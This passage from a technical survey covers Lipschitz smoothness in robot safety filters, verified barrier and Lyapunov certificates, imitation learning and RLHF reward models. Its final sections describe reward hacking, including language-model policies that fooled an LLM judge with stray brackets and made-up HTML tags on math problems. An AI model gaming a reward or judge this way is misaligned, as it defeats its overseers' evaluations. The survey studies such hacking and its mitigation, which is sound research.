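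The target slope was 0.1 for the car and 0.02 for the robot arm. At a slope of 0.02, the score rises from −1 to 1 over a distance of 100 in the latent space. As with the Wasserstein critic, the actual slope can exceed the target. If all safe and failed states of the car lay 20 units apart on a line, the first two parts would balance at a slope of 0.2, twice the target. Nakamura and colleagues observed this effect and kept $\lambda_w$ small.

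The penalty applies only to the failure score. Nothing directly limits the slope of the critic, which is the network that the filter consults.

The critic also needs training data from the task controller, because the safety policy's runs include few of the bold movements that the task controller will propose. LatentCBF therefore takes half of its simulated runs from the task controller. In one test, the robot repeatedly attempted an unsafe diagonal lift. When the critic was trained on the mixed data, the filter removed the upward part of the movement and let the robot slide the bag along the table. Without the mixed data, the robot moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

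### Results for the simulated car

The gradient penalty reduced the largest one-step jump in the failure score from 1.2 to 0.17, averaged over 100 unfiltered drives. Some of this drop may occur because a stronger penalty also shrinks the magnitude of the scores.

The F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy, rose slightly from 0.981 to 0.991, but it hides a shift in the type of error because it treats "safe" as the category to detect. False alarms fell from 2.5% to 0.6% of all states, while failures that the critic rated as safe rose from 0.63% to 1.0%. Only about 14% of the states were failures, so the share of failures missed rose from about 5% to about 7%.

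Without a filter, 41% of drives had no collisions. Both filters raised this to 97% with the classifier-style score and 100% with the smooth one, a difference of three drives. The table shows how much the filters changed the turn rate when they intervened, with standard deviations. The turn rate can range from −2 to 2.

| Filter | Classifier-style score | Smooth score |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1.5 ± 1.1 | 2.0 ± 1.3 |
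| Minimal change | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.1 ± 0.9 |

Nakamura and colleagues report that LatentCBF reduces the size of interventions by 45%, from 2.0 for a switching filter that uses the same smooth score to 1.1. Smoothing had made that switching filter worse, and the reduction is 27% against a switching filter with a classifier-style score. Between the two minimal-change filters, which differ only in the failure score, the reduction is 15%, with a wide spread in both filters' results. These averages also leave out how often each filter intervened, so many small corrections could add up to more interference than a few large ones.

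The effect of $\alpha$ is better evidence that the classifier-style score saturates. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.7 to 0.95 left the average intervention at 1.3 with the classifier-style score but lowered it from 1.3 to 1.1 with the smooth score. A designer can therefore use $\alpha$ to tune the smooth filter, although it had no advantage at 0.7.

### Results on the robot arm

On the real arm, the task controller was a diffusion model that generates movements. Its 215 training demonstrations deliberately included safe grasps at the open end of the bag and unsafe ones at the closed end. Each filter had 20 trials from each of three starting positions. The controller consistently acted unsafely from the first position, acted safely from the second, and varied in its behaviour from the third.

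| Filter | Failure score | Success, start 1 | Success, start 2 | Success, start 3 | Success, all | Spills, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% | 62% |
| Switching | Smooth | 10% | 100% | 5% | 38% | 0% |
| Minimal change | Classifier-style | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% | 0% |
| Minimal change | Smooth | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% | 0% |

Every filter prevented all spills, so smoothing made the robot more useful rather than safer. With the other two filters, the robot mostly stalled where it would otherwise have spilled the sweets. The project's website, *latent cbf* (2025), likewise describes the method as "just as safe as prior work". Even with no spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could be as high as about 5%.

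The improvement required both a smooth score and a minimal-change filter, as either one alone left success at 38%. Most of the improvement came from the first starting position. From the third, the robot succeeded in 8 of 20 trials, compared with 3 for the classifier-style version, a difference that could be due to chance. It stalled in the other 12, in some cases because the filter had pushed the arm into positions that were not in the task controller's training data.

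Nakamura and colleagues claim no formal guarantee because the latent state, the world model and the critic are all learned approximations. Formally verified barrier functions, covered in the next section, require much more knowledge of the system.

### Follow-up work

Knoedler, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2CBF*, tested a LatentCBF critic on a similar simulated car. The filter using this critic completed all 100 drives safely and made the smallest corrections of any filter in the comparison. They then replaced the two obstacles with a single one in the middle and retrained the world model and the failure score, but not the critic. Safe completion fell to 11%. Their own filter has no trained critic. It simulates a backup policy at every step and uses the worst failure score along the way. It completed 95% of drives safely before the change and 94% after. A critic learns from a particular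 failure score, so it needs retraining whenever the definition of failure changes.

Other researchers have adopted the minimal-change idea without the smooth score. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, built a filter whose safety rule is written as a sentence. When a proposed action scores too low, the filter picks the closest acceptable action from a sample, which worked better overall than switching to the safety policy. But one way they propose to obtain failure scores is to have a vision-language model label images and then convert the labels into two constants, which would bring back the saturation problem. *When World Models Lie* (2026) also describes the failure score as a learned classifier. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that existing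 filters rely too heavily on the world model's predictions.

As with the reinforcement-learning critics discussed earlier, a smooth score does not guarantee smooth movement. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the closest safe action may flip from a left turn to a right turn after a tiny change in position. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (Smaili and Berkane, 2025) points out that standard minimal-change filters also change their behaviour sharply when the safety condition starts to bind. The paper's filter phases in the correction as danger approaches, but it requires known equations of motion.

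Smoothing the world model might also reduce $L_f$. Sonigra and Kumar (2026), in *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics*, added a gradient penalty to the part of a world model that infers the latent state. Average performance on simulated control tasks improved by 17.7% when the model received physical measurements, and by less when it received images. They did not test safety. A world model that is smoother than reality could predict the wrong outcome when a slight difference in grip decides whether the bag spills.

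Smoothing cannot make up for safety information that the encoder loses. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) derives the safety margin that a barrier function on a latent state needs to protect the physical system. One part of the margin is $Le/r$, where $L$ is the barrier's steepest slope, $e$ is the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent state, and $r$ sets how quickly the barrier's value may fall. A flatter barrier makes this part smaller. The other part is how much true safety can vary among physical states that the encoder maps to the same latent state, and it does not depend on $L$.

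The second part can be infinite. In one example, a cart balances a pole on a track, and the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. Two runs had identical latent states throughout, but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9. No filter that receives only this latent state could have distinguished the two runs.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) reports nearly the same failure in a learned encoder. A ball had to roll through a maze containing a block visible to the camera. The world model's encoder gave almost identical latent states to scenes that differed only in the block's position. A failure score with a limited slope has to give such scenes almost the same value, even if the same push is safe in one and causes a collision in the other.

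Each filter was set to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The filter that used the world model's encoder refused 30% of safe actions, and the ball reached 39% of the reachable goals. With a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, the filter refused 16% of safe actions and the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, as many as without a filter, although the ball hit walls in 6% of runs instead of 1%.

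## Lipschitz bounds in barrier and Lyapunov certificates

The safety filter for the bag-carrying robot relies on a learned critic that nobody has verified. If engineers know a system's equations of motion, they can instead prove that a learned certificate's conditions hold at every state. A Lipschitz bound lets them do this with a finite number of checks.

### Why the conditions must hold at every state

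Suppose that a system under its controller moves from state $x$ to state $f(x)$ in one step. A barrier function $B$ is negative at every unsafe state and satisfies

$$B(f(x)) \ge \alpha B(x)$$

wherever $B(x) \ge 0$, for a fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This has the same form as the minimal-change filter's condition. The value can shrink towards zero but never cross it, so a system that starts with $B \ge 0$ stays safe forever.

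A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that the system settles. It must have a lower bound and fall by at least a fixed amount at every step outside a target region. For example, if $V$ starts at 1, cannot go below 0 and falls by at least 0.005 per step outside the target region, the system reaches that region within 200 steps.

Both proofs apply their condition at each step in turn, so a single state that violates it can invalidate them. Random tests can miss such states, just as they miss narrow steep regions, yet the system may reach them often because a controller tends to steer it along the same few paths.

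### The grid-and-slope argument

The following method extends a finite set of checks to every state:

1. Define the slack $g(x) = B(f(x)) - \alpha B(x)$. The barrier condition holds wherever $g(x) \ge 0$.
2. Divide the region where $B \ge 0$ into cells, and compute $g$ at the centre of each. Let $s$ be the smallest result.
3. Find an upper bound $L_g$ on the Lipschitz constant of $g$.
4. Check that no cell extends further than $s/L_g$ from its centre. The slack can then fall by at most $s$ within a cell, so it is never negative.

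This is the certified radius again, with $g$ as the score and zero as the threshold. To find $L_g$, we compare the slack at two states:

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le |B(f(x)) - B(f(x'))| + \alpha\,|B(x) - B(x')| \le L_B(L_f + \alpha)\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Here $L_B$ is the Lipschitz constant of the barrier function, and $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of one step of the system, including its controller. With $L_B = 2.5$, $L_f = 1.1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the bound is 5. The methods described earlier for bounding a network's Lipschitz constant can give $L_B$, but $L_f$ also depends on the physics of the system.

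### How many cells the proof needs

Suppose the Lipschitz bound is 5 in the maximum-change distance and the smallest slack is 0.1. Each cell may extend 0.02 from its centre, so it is 0.04 wide and an axis of length 1 needs 25 cells. The table compares this with a bound of 1 and the same slack.

| State variables | Cells, bound of 5 | Cells, bound of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 625 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 15,625 |
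| 12 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁸ |
| 24 | 3.6 × 10³³ | 6 × 10¹⁶ |

At a million checks per second, the six-variable proof with a bound of 5 takes about four minutes, and the twelve-variable proof takes about 1,900 years. Reducing the bound to 1 cuts the twelve-variable proof to about four minutes, but the number of checks still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a 24-variable proof would again take about 1,900 years.

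If the bound of 5 uses Euclidean distance instead, the cells must be narrower by a factor of $\sqrt n$. With six variables, that means 62 cells per axis, or 5.7 × 10¹⁰ in total.

Training has to increase the slack relative to the slope, since dividing $B$ by 5 would shrink both.

A program can also use larger cells where the condition holds with more slack. In *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025) increase the slack by using a smaller $\alpha$ after training, which still proves that the system stays safe. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 0.2 adds 0.3 to the slack at a state where $B = 0.5$ but nothing at the boundary, where $B = 0$, so only the states near the boundary need a fine grid. In an example with two state variables, this reduced the number of checks from 2.1 million to about 110,000.

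Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, also compute the slope at each cell's centre and bound how quickly it can change. Suppose the slack along one axis is 0.1 at the centre, its slope there is 1, and the slope changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. The slack then stays positive within 0.073 of the centre, compared with 0.02 if we assume a slope of 5 throughout. Their program starts with large cells and splits only those that fail. The worst-case number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

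Other methods avoid the grid. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for ReLU networks, which can also be used to prove that a certificate is wrong. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a loss that reaches zero only if the certificate is valid, and reports success on every benchmark tested.

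Exact checks can also become infeasible as dimension grows. *SCORE* (2026) reports a comparison with a ten-minute limit, in which neural certificates checked by SMT solvers, which test logical and arithmetic conditions exactly, failed beyond two dimensions. The paper's own method handled a linear system with 500 dimensions but gives only a statistical guarantee.

Proofs for large systems usually exploit some special structure, as the freeway proof did. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) scaled to over 50 state variables by certifying regions with flat faces, for which the safety condition reduces to checking signs.

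### Training until the verifier succeeds

*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) combines the grid check with Lipschitz regularisation for systems with random disturbances. The certificate is a ranking supermartingale, a non-negative function $V$ that falls on average by at least a fixed amount at each step outside the target. Dividing the starting value of $V$ by that amount gives an upper bound on the average time to reach the target.

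Two programs take turns. The learner trains $V$ on the grid states, using sampled disturbances to estimate the average next value. The verifier then computes a Lipschitz bound $L_V$ for the trained network and checks at every grid state that

$$\mathbb{E}[V(\text{next state})] < V(x) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid state, $L_\pi$ is the controller's Lipschitz constant, and $L_f$ now describes the system without its controller. The formula for $K$ is the earlier bound with $\alpha = 1$. If the check fails at some states, the learner samples more disturbances there and trains again.

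A steeper $V$ has to fall further at each step to pass the check, so the learner adds a penalty when the Lipschitz constant $L_V$ exceeds a threshold. The paper's printed formula has the sign reversed and would penalise small constants. The verifier needs a proven upper bound on the average of $V$, which sampling cannot give, so it divides the possible disturbances into cells and uses an upper bound on $V$ in each.

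Lechner and colleagues verified two systems, each with two state variables. One took four rounds and the other, an inverted pendulum, took two. In 2022, *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems* and *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* extended the loop to train the controller together with the certificate.

This kind of certificate can need a very large Lipschitz constant to prove a very high safety probability. If a non-negative quantity starts at 1 and never rises on average, it reaches a million with probability at most one in a million. To prove 99.9999% safety this way, the certificate must be at most 1 at every starting state and at least a million at every unsafe state. If a starting state and an unsafe state are a distance of 1 apart, the certificate's Lipschitz constant is at least 999,999.

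In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) solved this by training the network to output the logarithm of the certificate. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, so the minimum slope falls to 13.8. They also tightened the Lipschitz bounds and refined the grid only where a check failed and finer cells could help. Together, these changes let them verify safety probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

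### Certificates that tolerate disturbances

A real system's next state may differ slightly from the one its equations predict. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, trained certificates that allow for this. Their function $V$ is at most 1 at the starting states and higher at unsafe states, and it falls by at least $\eta$ per step until the system reaches its goal. A disturbance of size $\delta$ can raise the next value by at most $L_V\delta$, so $V$ still falls if

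$$\delta < \eta / L_V.$$

The experiments compared standard training with three alternatives. The first penalises the product of the layers' norms when it exceeds a limit, and the second requires $V$ to fall by an extra $L_V\delta$ at each training state. The third, adversarial training, searches for the worst disturbance at each state. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, with two state variables, and docking a spacecraft, with four. After training, an exact neural-network verifier searched for the largest disturbance each certificate could tolerate.

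The certified sizes in the table are averages over five runs. The success rates come from simulations with adversarial disturbances of the size shown.

| Training | Certified, pendulum | Certified, docking | Success, pendulum at 0.01 | Success, docking at 0.03 | Success, docking at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0042 | 0.0086 | 39% | 41% | 34% |
| Limited layer product | 0.0072 | 0.0163 | 70% | 100% | 83% |
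| Extra fall | 0.0062 | 0.0154 | 69% | 100% | 86% |
| Adversarial | 0.0081 | 0.0124 | 89% | 51% | 17% |

Wang and colleagues report that certified bounds improved by "up to 4.6 times" and success rates by up to 2.4 times. The first figure comes from a single comparison on the pendulum, where the bound rose by 460%, from 0.0015 to 0.0084, making it 5.6 times as large. Over five runs, limiting the layer product improved the average bound by a factor of only 1.7 on the pendulum and 1.9 on docking. The second figure is the rise from 41% to 100% on docking, averaged over two trained models per method. With random disturbances of 0.05, every method succeeded in every trial, so random tests would have shown no difference between the methods.

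The Lipschitz formula alone would have certified a much smaller tolerance than the exact verifier did. For the pendulum, $\eta$ was 0.005 and the limit on the layer product was 3, which corresponds to a Lipschitz bound of 4.24 in the maximum-change distance. The formula then gives a tolerance of about 0.0012, while the verifier proved 0.0084 for the same certificate. Wang and colleagues also overwrite the network's output with a fixed high value at unsafe states. The overwritten function jumps at the edge of the unsafe region, so the network's Lipschitz bound no longer applies there. In these experiments, regularisation was therefore useful mainly for producing certificates that the verifier could prove robust.

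The limit cannot be arbitrarily low, because $V$ has to fall by $\eta$ within the distance the system moves in one step. On the docking task, training succeeded with a limit of 1 but did not converge within 12 hours with a limit of 0.8.

### Neural Lander

In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) used a Lipschitz bound in a stability proof that needs no grid, because the Lyapunov function is a simple formula. Their network predicts the aerodynamic force on a quadrotor, which is hard to model near the ground because the rotors' airflow interacts with the surface. They trained it on about 350 seconds of flight by an expert pilot, with spectral normalisation on every layer. The controller subtracts the predicted force from the thrust it would otherwise request.

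The predicted force depends on the motor commands, which the controller has not yet computed, so the controller predicts the force from its previous command. Suppose the correct command satisfies $u = 10 - 0.5u$. Starting from 0, repeated substitution gives 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, which approach the solution of 6.67. With $u = 10 - 2u$, the same substitution gives 10, −10 and 30, which move further from the solution. In general, the commands converge if the network's Lipschitz constant $L_a$, multiplied by the largest change in command per unit of force, is below 1.

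Shi and colleagues then proved that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_m}{\Lambda\,(k - L_a\rho)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_m$ is the largest error in the predicted force, $k$ and $\Lambda$ are controller settings, and $\rho$ limits how much the command can change between updates. A smaller $L_a$ reduces the final position error if the other quantities stay the same. But if the real force changes more sharply than $L_a$ allows, $\varepsilon_m$ grows.

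The proof assumes that the change in command is at most $\rho$ times a combined error in position and velocity. This cannot hold exactly while the drone accurately follows a changing path, because the command would have to stop changing whenever the error reached zero. Allowing a small additional change $c$ would repair the proof and replace $\varepsilon_m$ with $\varepsilon_m + L_a c$.

In flight tests, the learned model reduced the height error at landing from 13 centimetres to zero. When the drone flew a loop partly over a table, the model reduced the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres. Without spectral normalisation, the controller sometimes produced unexpected commands that led to a crash, although the paper does not give the number of crashes. *Neural-Swarm* (2020) applies the same normalisation to drones that fly close together.

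### Assumptions about the real system

These proofs apply to a real machine only if it satisfies their assumptions. Some disturbances, such as wind or a new payload, change during flight. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) learn these disturbances as the system runs and control it more cautiously when the learned model is uncertain.

| Proof | What has to be true of the real system |
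|---|---|
| Mulagaleti and Del Prete | It follows the known equations, and $L_f$ is a true upper bound |
| Lechner and colleagues | Its equations, Lipschitz constant and distribution of disturbances are known, and it never leaves the target region |
| Badings and colleagues | Its equations are known and Lipschitz, and its disturbances are bounded with a known distribution |
| Wang and colleagues | Each step differs from the known equations by at most $\delta$ |
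| Wei and colleagues | It follows known smooth equations, plus a disturbance below a known limit |
| Shi and colleagues | The force prediction is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_m$, and commands change slowly enough |
| Pan and colleagues | Its dynamics and path are Lipschitz; the guarantee holds with a stated probability |

Some of these assumptions are hard to establish. Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimate $L_f$ in their example from sampled pairs of states. This gives only a lower bound, so the result is not yet a proof. Shi and colleagues need a limit on the prediction error over the whole operating range, which a few minutes of flight data cannot provide. Wei and colleagues treat finding such a limit as a separate problem. If the limit holds only with a certain probability, so does their guarantee.

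Model error and cell size both use up the slack. In the grid example, $L_B$ was 2.5 and the slack was 0.1. If the real next state can differ from the predicted one by 0.01, the error uses up 0.025 of the slack. The cells can then extend only 0.015 from their centres, and the six-variable proof needs 1.5 billion of them, about six times as many as before. An error of 0.04 uses up all the slack, so the proof fails however fine the grid is.

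## Smoothness in learned rewards

A learned reward is a critic whose score a second model, the policy, learns to maximise. Steep places in the score matter more here than in a critic that only rates occasional inputs, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including narrow peaks where the learned reward is high by mistake.

Suppose a reward model scores 99.9% of possible responses correctly and gives the other 0.1% ten points too many. Its average error on randomly chosen responses is only 0.01 points. But if a system generates 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 is overscored. With 5,000 responses, the chance is over 99%. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the learned reward, or proxy reward, without raising the reward that people want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large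 Models* (2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues in which the gap between the two rewards grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger.

A Lipschitz bound limits how narrow a false peak can be. If the proxy reward has constant $L$, the true reward has constant $L^*$, and the two agree at some input, they can differ by at most $(L + L^*)d$ at a distance $d$ from that input. If both constants are 1, an error of 10 can occur only at a distance of at least 5 from every input the proxy scores correctly.

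### Imitation learning with a discriminator as the reward

In adversarial imitation learning, a robot learns a task from an expert's recorded movements instead of a hand-written reward. As in a GAN, a discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. It outputs the probability $D$ that a state and action came from the expert, and the learner typically receives the reward $-\log(1-D)$.

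Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied a version of adversarial imitation learning that needs less data because it reuses stored experience. Each task came with ten expert recordings of about 1,000 steps each, and they kept every twentieth step. That leaves about 500 examples, each consisting of 393 numbers for the simulated humanoid. A discriminator can memorise a set this small, which makes the reward high at those points and low everywhere else.

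When a learned reward is flat apart from narrow peaks, the learner has no gradient to follow in the flat regions, like a GAN's generator facing a perfect discriminator. The peaks also carry over to the critic, because it is trained on the reward plus its own estimate for the next step. The policy is then optimised towards the critic's peaks.

Blondé and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots, with five random seeds per method. Each run used 16 parallel workers and lasted 12 or 48 hours. Without a gradient penalty, the learner collected almost no reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly, and adding randomly softened labels helped much more, but the results were still far below the expert's. With the gradient penalty from Wasserstein critics, the learner came close to the expert.

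The penalty mattered much less when the learner used only fresh experience and estimated values from whole runs. It could then reach peak performance without a penalty, and on two of the five robots in that test it did so sooner than with one. This fits the explanation that a peaked reward causes failure because the critic relies on its own estimates.

Penalising the discriminator's slopes on the lines between the learner's behaviour and the expert's worked better than penalising them in a wide cloud around either one. Blondé and colleagues suggest that the lines form a gradual path towards the expert. They measured how well the discriminator met the slope limit at the actions the learner took, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was near 0 without a penalty, between 0.1 and 0.7 with the clouds, and about 1 with the lines. Methods with higher scores earned higher returns. The scale is lenient,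 since a slope of 1.1 against a limit of 1 still scores 0.99.

The slope of the reward is the slope of $D$ divided by $1-D$, so limiting the slope of $D$ does not fully limit the slope of the reward. At $D = 0.5$ the reward is twice as steep as $D$, and at $D = 0.99$ it is a hundred times as steep. In practice, the learner's scores should settle near 0.5, where the discriminator can no longer distinguish the learner from the expert.

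The paper also gives a formula for how steep the value function can be when the reward has Lipschitz constant $\delta$. The printed proof adds squared gradient lengths where it should add the lengths themselves, and the formula fails in a simple case. Suppose the state never changes, the reward is $\delta$ times the state, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The value is then $10\delta$ times the state, but the formula allows a slope of only $2.3\delta$. A corrected bound is

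$$\frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma A\sqrt{1 + B^2}},$$

where $A$ limits the steepness of one step of the system and $B$ that of the policy. It requires $\gamma A\sqrt{1+B^2} < 1$, which is similar to the condition in the LatentCBF theorem and just as hard to meet over long horizons.

### Whether smoothness is the cause

A much larger study weakens the claim in the title of the 2020 paper. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices. Regularising the discriminator mattered only on harder tasks, such as the humanoid. Spectral normalisation was the best method overall, but dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and weight decay (penalising large weights), both standard ways to reduce overfitting, often did as well.

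Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother. That is plausible, but both methods also make memorising harder in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that smoothness is what helps.

The two studies also had different results for spectral normalisation, which did little on its own in the smaller one. Tuning may explain the difference. Orsini and colleagues varied the regulariser and the discriminator's learning rate together, and found that the best regulariser depended strongly on that learning rate, which sometimes had to be 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. A designer should therefore try a lower learning rate before concluding that a discriminator needs a gradient penalty.

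### Steering a language model towards flat optima

Language models often learn from a reward model trained on human comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns scores that predict their choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer the first response is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The preference loss is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to people's choices.

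*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) divides remedies for reward hacking into those that make the reward model more robust and those that restrict how the policy changes. The most common restriction is a KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as its output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. This reduces hacking but also limits what the policy can learn.

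Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the policy move far from its starting point but steer it away from sharp peaks. If $J(\phi)$ is the average proxy reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$, training maximises

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ now sets the strength of the penalty. Each update has three steps:

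1. Sample responses, score them and compute the gradient $g$ of the training loss.
2. Move the parameters by a small amount $\varepsilon g$ and compute a new gradient $g'$ from the same responses.
3. Return to the original parameters and update them with $g + \gamma(g' - g)/\varepsilon$.

In one set of experiments, this increased the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

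This penalty concerns how fast the policy's average reward changes with the policy's parameters. It leaves the reward model as steep as before, so an attacker who searches the reward model directly can still find the same peaks. A Wasserstein critic's penalty, by contrast, acts on the slope with respect to the input.

### From flat optima to accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues connect the penalty to the accuracy of the proxy reward in three steps. The first step, a familiar result from supervised learning, is that penalising the gradient favours flat optima, where small changes to the parameters hardly reduce the reward.

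The second step goes from parameters to responses. It treats each response as a point in space that the policy draws from a Gaussian distribution around an average response. Changing the parameters moves the average. If the reward barely changes when the average moves, the proxy reward cannot be steep there. The argument also assumes that the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance.

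Call two responses a sharp pair if they lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. Such a pair needs a slope above $K/\delta$ somewhere between them. If the slope at the average response is at most $G$, it stays below $K/\delta$ within a distance of

$$r = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\frac{K}{\delta} - G\Big).$$

With $K/\delta = 20$, $G = 5$ and $\beta = 3$, this distance is 5. At least one response in every sharp pair must then be more than 5 from the average, so sharp pairs are rare if the policy seldom produces such responses.

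This step has a gap. Calculating $G$ requires a distance that the average response can move in every direction without losing much reward. The paper gives only an upper limit on that distance, based on the direction in which the parameters move the response most. A valid proof has to use the direction in which they move it least, and the resulting guarantee may be much weaker.

The third step shows that sharp pairs make the proxy reward inaccurate. If the true reward has Lipschitz constant $L$, two responses within $\delta$ of each other differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. People therefore prefer the better one with a probability of at most $\sigma(L\delta)$. For a sharp pair, the proxy predicts a preference stronger than $\sigma(K)$. When $K > L\delta$, the two probabilities differ by at least $\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)$, and a standard inequality turns this difference into extra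 loss:

$$\text{excess preference loss} \ \ge\ 2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P(\text{sharp pair}).$$

If $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.2$ and 10% of the pairs the policy generates are sharp, then $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ and $\sigma(0.2) = 0.550$. The excess loss is therefore at least $2 \times 0.331^2 \times 0.1$, or about 0.02. For comparison, guessing every preference at random gives a total loss of 0.69. The bound also levels off for higher peaks. Raising $K$ from 2 to 10 only increases it to about 0.04, although optimisation pushes a policy much harder toward a false peak five times as high.

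The inequality implies that a proxy with many sharp pairs is inaccurate, but a proxy with no sharp pairs can also be inaccurate. A constant score, for example, has none. Flatness therefore removes only one source of error.

### Results with reward models

In experiments on summarising Reddit posts, Ackermann and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement, which let them measure the preference loss throughout training. They first tested reference resets, an existing technique that replaces the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy at regular intervals, here usually every 200 steps. In one run, the gradient, the sharpness of the optimum and the preference loss fell together towards the end of each interval.

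When quantities fall together in a single run, that is weak evidence that one causes another. A better test varied the strength of the explicit gradient penalty. Stronger penalties led to a lower preference loss, which could fall below its starting value.

For a policy with 1 billion parameters, resets raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62% with an ordinary KL penalty to 78%. They made no difference for one of the four policies. Weakening the KL penalty instead did not produce the same gains.

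The explicit penalty was then tested on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and judged the final responses. The table shows how often these beat the reference responses.

| Policy parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
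| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

The middle row is one of three repetitions, each with a newly trained starting policy and reward model. Averaged across the three, the gradient penalty reached 32.6%, resets 30.6% and the KL penalty 30.4%. Resets scored highest in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. The gradient penalty's results ranged from 28% to 40%, so the starting policy and reward model mattered more than the choice of method.

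### Mathematics runs in which the policy fooled the judge

The clearest cases of hacking came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A program checked the answers in some runs, and in others a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, given the correct solution, scored them from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

| Policy parameters | Reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
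|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion | Program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion | Judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion | Judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller policy learned to produce extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge rewarded. The judge's scores rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The gradient grew as the hacking began, which suggests a team could monitor it as a warning sign. The larger policy ended up far worse than before training.

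The gradient penalty also made a weak judge more useful. With it, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge gave about the same final accuracy as a 4-billion-parameter judge without it, in 84 minutes of training instead of 88.

The comparison with the KL penalty is less certain here than on AlpacaFarm, because neither penalty's strength was tuned for these problems. The results for the larger policy appear to come from single runs.

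Some of the benefit is probably unrelated to false peaks. The gradient penalty also improved accuracy when a program checked the answers. On MATH, a set of harder problems, it raised final accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Without it, accuracy on the hardest group of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000. Steadier training is a simpler explanation for the benefit than reduced reward hacking, because a program that marks answers correctly offers little to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues, however, count this decline as a form of reward hacking.

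### Distances between texts and flat errors

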